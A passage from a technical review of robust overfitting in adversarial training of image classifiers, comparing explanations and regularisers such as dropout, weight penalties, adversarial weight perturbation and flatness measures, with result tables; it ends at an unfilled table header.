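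The weak point in Dong and colleagues' argument is the claim that a perturbed image has a different true label. At 8/255, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, and the definition of adversarial error assumes that the label has not changed. They estimate the true label from the predictions of trained networks, but checking it directly would require people to relabel perturbed images. A weaker version of their argument may still hold, in which the perturbation reduces the evidence for the label that the network can use.

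On this view, a regulariser should make the labels of ambiguous perturbed images less certain, and more so at larger perturbation radii.

### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that the network learns features that classes share early in training, when almost any evidence reduces the loss, and later stops using them to reduce the loss further. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both a car and a lorry, so a training label that gives the lorry a probability of zero penalises the network for using wheels to recognise a car. The network then relies on features that belong to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof, and an attacker has less evidence to overcome.

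To measure this, they multiply each feature in the last hidden layer by its weight for a class, and average the products over attacked test images of that class. If two classes have similar averages across the features, the network uses the same features for both. The similarity score is the sum of the positive cosine similarities between these averages over all ordered pairs of different classes, so with ten classes it can be at most 90.

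On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the score was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. It also fell after the best checkpoint on two other datasets, under ℓ2 attacks and in a small transformer, but it changed little late in normal training. The score alone does not determine robustness, because the final network had a much lower score than the network at epoch 10 but higher robust accuracy (42.5% against 36.9%).

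Wei and colleagues support the idea with a three-class model, in which each class has a feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. To classify an image correctly, the network must favour the right class over both rivals. The image's own feature counts against both, but each of its two shared features counts only against the rival that lacks it. The attacker can choose the rival against which the shared evidence is weaker, and the mean of that weaker evidence is lower by σ/√π. Working through their loss function, training keeps the shared features only if

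$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

whereas it keeps the class's own feature up to a radius of μ/2.

They also prove that shared features always help the right class beat any single rival under attack. This doesn't show that training discards something useful, because the right class has to beat all its rivals at once. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, training drops the shared features because they no longer help. Giving them the same weight as the class's own feature would raise the chance of beating a given rival from 66% to 71%, but lower the chance of beating both rivals from 66% to 57%. Evidence that real networks lose useful features therefore has to come from the measurements.

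Those measurements are mostly correlations. The main intervention is distillation, in which a network trains on another network's predictions. It kept the similarity score almost steady and reduced overfitting, but it also softens the labels, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. A more direct test would use a network designed to keep its shared features, which Wei and colleagues leave to future work. If they are right, the best regulariser would let the network give some probability to similar classes, such as lorry for a car. Spreading probability equally over all classes would be cruder.

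### Perturbations that make features generalise worse

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, also blame features, but they focus on training images the network already fits well. At epoch 100, they picked out the CIFAR-10 images whose loss under attack was below 1.7. Removing these images from training greatly reduced the later decline in robustness, but keeping them and no longer perturbing them did not. They conclude that the natural images induce the overfitting and that perturbations make their features generalise worse. But training on unperturbed images also encourages the network to use fragile features, so the second experiment is not a neutral test.

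They also produced the effect on purpose. Between epochs 50 and 100, before robust overfitting normally begins, they shifted the training images in the direction opposite to an attack and then attacked them as usual. Robust test accuracy fell, and larger shifts made it fall further. When they increased the shift gradually, the learning curves resembled those of robust overfitting. Shifting the training images away from the attack should make them easier than the test images, so the experiment shows that training on images that are too easy can harm robustness. It does not show that ordinary adversarial training declines for this reason.

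One of their remedies is a stronger attack on the images that the network fits well. When the attack radius on these images was 16/255 or more, the decline almost disappeared. This fits poorly with the claim that perturbations cause the decline. A simpler explanation is that the stronger attack stops the network from fitting these images so closely.

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the remedy raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 42.01% to 45.97% but lowered final natural accuracy from 84.11% to 78.04%. The drop from the best to the final checkpoint was still 3.4 points, compared with 6.1 without the remedy. A regulariser based on this explanation would keep well-fitted images difficult by strengthening the attacks or altering the images.

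### Sudden confidence in particular images

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, look for a shared cause of overfitting in normal and adversarial training. They find that the network suddenly becomes confident about many training images after the learning rate drops, and call this over-memorisation.

Lin and colleagues trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 and counted an image as high-confidence when the network gave its correct class more than about 82% probability. The share of such images jumped by 20% during training. They then removed different groups of images from the rest of the run. Final test error was 4.84% with all images, 4.42% without those that became high-confidence in the jump, and 5.57% without those that were high-confidence before it. The network hardly forgot the newly high-confidence images,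 even though it no longer trained on them. Removing them lowered the error by only 0.4 points, so over-memorisation does little harm in normal training.

The same jump in confidence occurred in adversarial training. The network was confident about largely the same images with and without perturbation, so Lin and colleagues used the loss on unaltered images to decide which ones to remove. They removed images with a loss below 1.5, which means the network gave the correct class a probability above 22%. The network probably exceeds 22% on most images it classifies correctly, so this threshold removes far more than a few memorised images.

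Removing the supposed cause made the network less robust, but PGD did not detect this. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, final accuracy fell from 42.70% to 32.90%, and the drop from the best to the final checkpoint grew from 5.3 to 10.0 points. Under PGD, final accuracy rose from 45.16% to 52.52%, and the drop shrank from 7.2 to 3.0 points. The removal experiment by Yu and colleagues used a similar threshold, equivalent to 18% probability, so its result also needs checking with a stronger attack.

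Lin and colleagues had more success when they kept the images the network was confident about but altered them repeatedly until it became less sure. With RandAugment, a standard set of random alterations, this raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 44.27% to 46.62% and reduced the drop after the best checkpoint from 4.1 to 1.8 points. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting in single-step training on CIFAR-10. So a regulariser should probably reduce the network's confidence in these images rather than discard them.

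### Where the explanations fit together and where they conflict

Hard images and mismatched labels may be two descriptions of the same problem. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting vanished when they trained only on images that several networks classified with high confidence, which is close to removing the hard images. Both explanations imply that hard images should have less certain labels. With such labels, the loss would penalise the network less for using shared features.

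Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest why some images may have no robust feature for the network to learn. They suppose that each class has two features, and that most images show both but some show only one. Learning the second feature always lowers natural training error. Under attack, however, a newly learned feature is easy to disturb, so the attacker can use it to make the network misclassify images that it already classifies correctly by the first feature. In their numerical example, adversarial training error would rise by about 15 points when the network began learning the second feature. The network may therefore never learn it, and would then have to memorise the images that show only that feature in order to fit them. Zhou and Pei use this argument to explain the loss of natural accuracy, but it would also explain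 why hard images become harder under attack.

The explanations conflict over which images to restrain. Lee and colleagues would restrain the hard ones, while Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues would restrain those that the network already fits. The two groups can overlap, because the network fits a hard image well once it has memorised it. In normal training, Lin and colleagues found that only the images on which the network had newly become confident did harm, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' view. But a threshold on the current loss also selects the easy images, which networks need to become robust.

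They also conflict over stronger attacks. If perturbation makes labels wrong, a larger radius should add label noise and make overfitting worse, yet Yu and colleagues reduced overfitting by enlarging the radius on images the network already fitted well. These images may be clear enough that their labels remain suitable even after a large perturbation. Changing the radius separately for easy and hard images, while keeping the labels fixed, would help to separate the two effects.

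## Do ordinary regularisers close the gap?

Weight penalties and dropout, both standard in normal training, limit how closely a network can fit its training set. If robust overfitting comes from fitting some images too closely, they should also help in adversarial training. In experiments they do narrow the adversarial gap, but often mainly by making the network less robust on its training images.

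### How weight penalties and dropout work

The ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each training step. The ℓ1 penalty, which sums the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, shrinks every weight by the same amount, so it pushes small weights to zero and leaves a few larger ones.

In a linear classifier, an ℓ1 penalty directly limits the norm that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. Many deep networks, however, use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread. This cancels the effect of halving all the weights just before the normalisation, so shrinking those weights does not by itself limit an attacker.

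Dropout turns each unit off with probability p at every training step and scales up the remaining units to compensate. The network cannot rely on one fixed group of units to recognise a particular image, which should make memorisation harder. In a linear model, dropout on the inputs adds noise to the score with variance p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared products of weight and input. Training then favours many small contributions over a few large ones. Dropout therefore resembles an ℓ2 penalty more than an ℓ1 penalty, so linear theory gives no special reason to use it against ℓ∞ attacks.

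### Weight penalties on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with four strengths of ℓ1 penalty and six of ℓ2. The table gives their results for the best strength of each. For early stopping, the "final" network is the checkpoint chosen on held-out images.

| Method | Best adversarial test error (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) | Natural test error, best (%) | Natural test error, final (%) |
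|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The preprint's main table misprints the ℓ2 rise as 55.2, repeating the final error. Its appendix gives the correct rise of 8.8 points but lists an inconsistent final error of 51.4%. Both final errors are well above the 46.9% from early stopping.

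Neither penalty prevented robust overfitting. Natural error rose by less than a point in both runs, so almost all of the decline in robust accuracy came from increased boundary error.

Combining the ℓ2 penalty with early stopping lowered the best adversarial error by only 0.3 points, which is within the sampling error of the test set. Natural error at that checkpoint was 3.3 points lower than with early stopping alone. That could be a real benefit, but it comes from a single run.

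The early-stopped network already used the usual weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment tests whether a stronger penalty can replace early stopping. It doesn't show that weight decay is useless.

With weak penalties, adversarial test error still rose late in training. The strongest penalties prevented this rise and made the training and test curves coincide, but they closed the generalisation gap by making the networks underfit, and both errors were high. Rice and colleagues found no strength that removed the overfitting without causing underfitting, although most of the strengths they tested were a factor of ten apart.

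One possible reason is that a weight penalty affects everything the network learns. If robust overfitting comes from a minority of images, a penalty strong enough to stop the network memorising them may also stop it learning useful features from the rest. Lee and colleagues likewise found that label smoothing had little effect until they concentrated it on the hard images.

Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty narrowed the adversarial gap on MNIST, both in linear classifiers and in a four-layer network. Underfitting may also explain this result.

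### Dropout on SVHN and CIFAR-10

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested dropout because they believed that poor generalisation, not the data, was limiting robust networks. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ in at least one pixel value by at least 0.21 of the pixel range, about seven times the attack radius, so an attacker cannot turn one into the other. They also trained a wide residual network with access to the test images, which reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. A standard architecture can therefore fit both the training and test images robustly, though it might still fail on other images.

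They then trained wide 40-layer residual networks with and without dropout at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. The dropout rate was 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. They used PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training, which here adds the natural loss to a weighted adversarial loss. The table shows each result without dropout, then with it. Robust training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the gap they report.

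| Dataset | Training method | Robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | Natural gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD training | 79.9 → 64.4 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 25.7 → 6.5 | 5.1 → −0.1 |
| SVHN | Robust self-training | 87.4 → 66.5 | 51.4 → 55.2 | 36.0 → 11.3 | 6.9 → 1.9 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 82.0 → 69.2 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 23.9 → 6.0 | 5.4 → 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 93.5 → 87.1 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 49.9 → 44.1 | 16.3 → 14.5 |
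| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training | 85.3 → 73.3 | 41.8 → 40.2 | 43.5 → 33.1 | 15.9 → 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 91.2 → 78.8 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 42.7 → 26.5 | 14.5 → 11.9 |

Dropout narrowed both gaps in every case, and the adversarial gap narrowed more than the natural one. But the adversarial gap narrowed mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell. For PGD training on SVHN, the adversarial gap shrank by 19.3 points, of which 15.5 came from lower training accuracy and 3.7 from higher test accuracy.

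On CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust test accuracy only with TRADES, by 3.7 points. Robust accuracy fell slightly with PGD training and robust self-training, so narrowing the gap did not make the models more robust under those two methods. Natural test accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.8 points. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

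### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yang and colleagues recommend combining dropout with robust training, while Rice and colleagues found that no ordinary regulariser improved much on early stopping. These conclusions seem to conflict mainly because the two groups judged success differently. Yang and colleagues looked largely at the gaps, whereas Rice and colleagues looked at adversarial test error. Yang and colleagues also did not compare their networks with early-stopped ones, and Rice and colleagues did not test dropout. In both groups' results for PGD training on CIFAR-10, ordinary regularisation did not produce a clearly more robust network.

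The baselines also differed. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, which may have made dropout more helpful. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.5% adversarial error without dropout, compared with 51.4% for Rice and colleagues' wide network at the end of its long training run. Yang and colleagues' lowest CIFAR-10 error with dropout was 47.7%, using TRADES training. Early-stopped PGD training had reached 43.2% with a shallower network, under a similar ten-step attack.

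Dropout looks better on SVHN, where TRADES with dropout had 36.8% adversarial error, against 39.0% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. But that network was much smaller and was trained with PGD rather than TRADES. When Yang and colleagues combined dropout with PGD training, the error was 42.1%, higher than that of the early-stopped network. A fair test would apply early stopping to the same network with and without dropout.

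### Matching the penalty to the attack

Neither comparison accounts for whether the regulariser suits the attack. An attacker who can change the input by at most ε in ℓp norm can reduce a linear classifier's margin by up to ε times the dual norm of its weights, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The relevant weight norm is therefore ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack.

For example, suppose every input, multiplied by its label, has one strong coordinate equal to 1 and a hundred weak ones equal to 0.2. Many linear classifiers give these inputs a margin of 1. The table compares the one that has the smallest ℓ2 norm with the one that has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

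| Classifier | Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak coordinate | ℓ∞ radius needed to fool it | ℓ2 radius needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 norm | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| Smallest ℓ1 norm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Using the weak coordinates makes a classifier more robust to an ℓ2 attacker, who has to divide a limited change among them, but less robust to an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every coordinate by the full amount. Each classifier is therefore more robust than the other to the attack that matches its norm.

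This example concerns the distance to the boundary, but generalisation also depends on the data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bound the adversarial test error when a linear rule assigns the labels and no allowed attack changes them. Their "dense" vectors have d entries of similar size, while "sparse" ones have only k such entries and zeros elsewhere. The table shows how the bounds grow for classifiers that fit the training set under ℓ∞ attack. It omits constants and a shared factor of 1/√n.

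| True weights | Inputs | With an ℓ1 limit | With an ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When the weights and inputs are both sparse, an ℓ∞ attack has the most effect on the choice between an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 limit on the weights. Without an attack, the two limits give similar bounds. With one, the ℓ2 bound gains a term that grows with √d, so the ℓ1 limit becomes preferable. But if the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the ℓ2 limit has the better bound even under attack. Matching the norm to the attack is therefore a useful starting point, but it can lead to the worse bound. These are also only upper bounds, so the classifier with the lower bound may not have the lower error.

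### The solution an optimiser prefers

Training can favour small weights even without a penalty. When many sets of weights fit the training data, the optimiser determines which set the model learns. This is called implicit regularisation or implicit bias. For a linear classifier trained with exponential loss on separable data, gradient descent approaches the direction of the separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, approaches that of the separator with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

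Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this preference persists in adversarial training. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the direction of the weights approaches the solution of

$$\min_{w}\; \|w\|_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

with r = 2 for gradient descent and r = 1 for coordinate descent. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and data that a linear classifier can separate under attack.

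The attack also acts as an ℓ1 penalty that strengthens with the radius. In the example with a hundred weak coordinates, gradient descent at a training radius of 0.1 gives a classifier that an ℓ∞ attack of 0.27 can fool, up slightly from 0.24. At a radius of 0.2 or more, the attacker can erase the weak coordinates, so gradient descent gives them no weight and finds the same classifier as coordinate descent. More generally, the choice of algorithm stops mattering at the largest radius at which the data remain separable.

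At smaller radii, the choice of optimiser can greatly affect robustness on new data. Suppose one input is always 5 times the label, and a hundred others are each +1 or −1 at random. After training on a single example at radius 0.5, gradient descent gives the useful input nine times as much weight as each random one. The classifier withstands the attack on its training example and almost never misclassifies an unaltered new example. On new examples, the useful input contributes 45 to the score, but the attack can remove 54.5, so the adversarial error is about 82%. Coordinate descent uses only the useful input and makes no errors, with or without the attack.

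Tsilivis and colleagues found similar differences in simulations with 512 inputs. With dense weights and inputs, the two algorithms generalised about equally well in normal training. In adversarial training with few examples, the adversarial gap was more than 20 points narrower with coordinate descent, although the bounds had predicted little difference. Coordinate descent lost its advantage when the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse.

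Changing how a model represents its weights can have the same effect as changing the algorithm. If each weight w is written as u² − v², the smallest possible value of u² + v² is |w|, reached when u or v is zero. Gradient descent on u and v therefore tends towards weights with a small ℓ1 norm. The theory guarantees only that it approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest norm, but in the simulations these models also had a narrower adversarial gap than models trained with ordinary gradient descent.

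The preferred norm is much harder to work out for deep networks, and no algorithm was consistently better in experiments. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 250 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 7 at a radius of 0.2, reached 100% robust training accuracy with both algorithms. Sign descent gave about 4 points higher robust test accuracy and avoided robust overfitting. But gradient descent did better in convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, especially with few images and a large radius.

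The optimiser can also affect robust overfitting on photographs, as Yan and colleagues found with Muon.

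## Do flatter minima close the gap?

Another way to regularise adversarial training is to seek a flat minimum, where the loss is low and barely rises when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the loss is just as low but rises steeply with the same small change. Adversarial weight perturbation, a regulariser built on this idea, has beaten early stopping, whereas ordinary weight penalties did not clearly do so.

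### Why a flat minimum might do better on new images

The loss on new images differs slightly from the loss on training images, so the best weights for the two also differ. Suppose the training loss for a single weight w is aw²/2, and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. Training finds w = 0, where the test loss is 0.005a. This is 0.05 in a flat minimum with a = 10, and 5 in a sharp one with a = 1,000. This argument for flat minima assumes that the test curve is mainly a shifted copy of the training curve, which may not be true of a real network.

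In adversarial training, flatness is measured on the adversarial loss, so the attack has to be repeated every time the weights change. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) points out that earlier studies reused images attacked with the original weights, which underestimates the loss at the changed weights. Those studies found no link between flatness and the adversarial gap.

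Wu and colleagues did find a link between flatness and the gap when they used fresh attacks. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The loss stayed flat around the weights until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then became sharper as the gap widened. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images.

### Why rescaling a layer breaks simple measures

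Most of these networks use units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output the same but changes how sensitive it is to a fixed change in one of those weights.

For example, an input of 1 gives an output of 1 whether the weights in two successive layers are 1 and 1 or 0.1 and 10. Lowering the first weight by 0.1 reduces the output to 0.9 in the first network and to zero in the second, so the second network is much sharper by an absolute measure.

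In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tested how rescaling a network affects a common measure of flatness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. The eigenvalue was 1,990 for their baseline network, 505 after they scaled the network up by a factor of two, and 7,936 after they scaled it down by half. Robustness was the same in all three cases.

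The solution is to measure the change to each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. The change v_l to the weights w_l of layer l must satisfy ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, with the same γ for every layer. In the two-weight example, lowering the first weight by 10% reduces the output by 10% in both networks.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network to keep its loss low even after the most damaging small change to its weights. Its objective is

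$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x_i'\in B(x_i)} L(w+v,\,x_i',\,y_i)$$

The attacker changes each image separately, but the weight change v is the same for the whole batch. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights w.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step in the weights that *raises* their average loss. This gives v, which the method limits to γ times the size of each layer.
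3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights w + v.
4. Restore the original weights w and use this gradient to update them.

For small γ, the maximum over v is approximately the ordinary adversarial loss plus γ times the sum over layers of each layer's weight norm times its gradient norm. AWP therefore penalises large gradients, especially in layers with large weights. The extra gradient computation adds about 8% to training time.

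Wu and colleagues compared AWP with ordinary PGD training. The table gives robust test accuracy (%) under 20-step PGD for 18-layer networks. They used γ = 0.01, except for the best-checkpoint results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, which come from a comparison that used γ = 0.005.

| Dataset | Attack | Best, PGD training | Best, with AWP | Final, PGD training | Final, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
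| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 41.33 | 45.60 | 35.27 | 44.66 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 66.87 | 72.57 | 65.03 | 67.73 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the final checkpoint and 2.6 at the best one, so most of the final gain came from avoiding robust overfitting. The best checkpoint improved by 2.6 to 5.8 points in every setting reported, which early stopping alone cannot achieve. On SVHN, robust accuracy still fell by 3 to 5 points after the best checkpoint, even with AWP.

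The gains also hold under AutoAttack, although some are small. In wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. With a method that uses extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%, and natural accuracy fell from 89.69% to 88.25%. AWP seems to help less when more data has already reduced overfitting.

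### Weight averaging

Weight averaging aims to find a point near the centre of a low-loss region, and the averaging itself requires no gradients. Gradient descent on small batches keeps moving around the region instead of settling at one point, so the average of the weights it visits should lie nearer the centre than most of the individual points.

A simple version adds up the weights at regular intervals late in training and divides by the number of copies. Another keeps a running average, which it updates after every training step:

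$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

The optimiser continues from the unaveraged weights w, so the average does not affect training. Only the final tests use the averaged weights. If the network uses batch normalisation, its stored means and variances must also match the averaged weights.

In a valley shaped like a parabola, averaging ten independent sets of weights scattered around the lowest point reduces the expected excess loss to a tenth. Weights from successive training steps are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Averaging also works only if the sets of weights lie in the same valley. Two separately trained networks may have learned the same features in different units, so their average can be useless.

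A running average of the weights with τ = 0.999 covers only about the last 1,000 steps, which is less than three epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Robust overfitting lasts for many epochs, so the averaged weights eventually overfit too.

The results of Stutz and colleagues fit this. Weight averaging lowered adversarial test error at the end of training from 62.8% to 60.0%, still 7 points higher than at the early-stopped checkpoint. At that checkpoint, the error was 53.0% with averaging and 54.6% without it, a difference about as large as the sampling error with only 1,000 test images. Other researchers combine weight averaging with self-distillation or data augmentation, which makes the effect of averaging harder to isolate.

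### Flatness and robustness across training methods

Stutz and colleagues also defined two numerical measures of flatness. If ρ(w) is the average adversarial loss on test images, recomputed with a new attack whenever the weights change, the measures are

$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\rho(w+v)\right]-\rho(w), \qquad \text{worst-case} = \max_{v}\,\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$$

Lower values mean a flatter minimum. The average-case measure uses ten random weight changes with γ = 0.5, so a layer can change by half its size. The worst-case measure searches for the most damaging change, with γ = 0.00075.

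They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs in many ways and tested them with AutoAttack. In the table, Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions, AutoAugment alters the training images automatically, and Mish is a smoother replacement for the usual ReLU activation function.

| Training | Adversarial training error (%) | Adversarial test error (%) | Test error with early stopping (%) | Average-case | Worst-case |
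|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 10.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Mish | 5.3 | 59.8 | 53.7 | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| Label smoothing | 8.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AWP | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
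| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the models, adversarial test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. This is surprising, because AWP trains against worst-case changes to the weights. Some methods also did not fit the overall correlation. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum by the average-case measure but had a higher test error than AWP, and weight averaging lowered the error without making the minimum flatter by that measure.

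The 0.85 is a correlation with test loss, not with the adversarial gap. Correlations with the gap can be calculated from the error rates that Stutz and colleagues list for 19 training variants, including the nine above. In this calculation, average-case flatness has a correlation of 0.86 with the gap, 0.66 with final adversarial test error and about zero with test error at the early-stopped checkpoint. The flatness of the final network therefore indicates how much it has overfitted, but not how robust the same method can be with early stopping.

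Confidence may also account for part of the correlation with test loss. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every class score, so the predicted classes stay the same but the network becomes more confident. The cross-entropy loss on badly misclassified images roughly doubles, and so does the effect of a given relative weight change on that loss. The measures correct for rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged, but not for rescaling that changes confidence. Label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, almost halved the average-case value while reducing test error by only 1.6 points.

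### Flatness and margin in 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested many such measures on a much more varied collection of 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They trained the networks with different architectures, training methods, numbers of attack steps, batch sizes and data augmentation, with or without extra data, AWP and early stopping. The adversarial gaps under ten-step PGD ranged from 0 to 70 points.

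They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. In the table, a "low-loss" network has an average adversarial training loss of at most 1.5. Path norm is the sum of the product of the squared weights along each path through the network.

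| Measure on training images | τ with the gap, all networks | τ with the gap, low-loss networks | τ with robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness value | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Worst-case sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Margin in predicted probability, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Size of the input gradient, natural images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
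| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

If higher average-case values mean sharper minima, as in Stutz and colleagues' definition, flatter networks tended to have higher robust test accuracy but also wider gaps. The wider gaps contradict the pattern in the 19 training variants. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues included normally trained networks, which have almost no robustness on training or test images and so have gaps near zero. If these networks are also sharp, they would make the correlation between sharpness and the gap negative. The correlation was indeed weaker among the low-loss networks, at −0.15, but still negative.

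Margin correlates with the gap much more strongly, but networks with larger margins on attacked training images had wider gaps, as well as higher robust test accuracy. A large training margin mostly means that the network fits its training images closely. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar adversarial training loss, the correlation between margin and the gap fell to 0.13. The networks with high robust test accuracy had adversarial training losses between 0.5 and 1.0, so increasing the margin seems to help only up to a point.

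Weight norms correlated better with the gap when the architecture was the same. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which appears in the Rademacher bounds for deep networks, had a correlation of 0.37 within an architecture but only 0.18 overall. None of the measures was reliable when just one training setting changed, because the correlations varied widely from case to case.

### Bounds based on noisy weights, and S2O

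The main theoretical argument for flatness comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which give an upper limit on the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. Wu and colleagues use a bound with three terms: the adversarial training error, the expected rise in that error when the noise is added, and a term for the size of the weights relative to the noise. The second term measures sharpness, and AWP minimises a worst-case version of it.

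The third term makes the bound uninformative in practice. An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights. With noise of about 1% of the total size of the weights and 50,000 training images, the third term is above 4,000.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, extend this kind of bound to noise that is correlated between weights. For ℓ2 attacks, with probability at least 1 − δ, they obtain

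$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} \le \hat{R}^{\,m}_{\mathrm{adv}} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,\Phi - \sum_l \ln\det C_l + \ln(nk/\delta)}{m^2\,n}}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the share of training images whose margin under attack is at most m. B is the largest input norm, k is the number of layers, and C_l is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer l. Φ grows with the weight norms and with the strength of the correlations. The determinant of C_l is 1 for uncorrelated noise and smaller otherwise. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 0.19, which adds 1.66 to the numerator.

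Jin and colleagues conclude from this that training should reduce the correlations. But the noise is part of the proof, and anyone applying the bound can choose it. Uncorrelated noise minimises both terms that depend on C_l, whatever the trained weights are. The bound therefore suggests a regulariser but does not prove that correlations in a trained network widen its gap.

Their method, second-order statistics optimization (S2O), estimates the correlations from the outputs of the network's units. Using both natural and attacked images, it penalises units whose outputs remain related after accounting for the other units. To save time, they apply it only to the last layer, and it adds about 20% to training time.

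The results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack show how the gain depends on the strength of the penalty, α.

| α | Natural test accuracy (%) | Robust training accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust test accuracy, PGD (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
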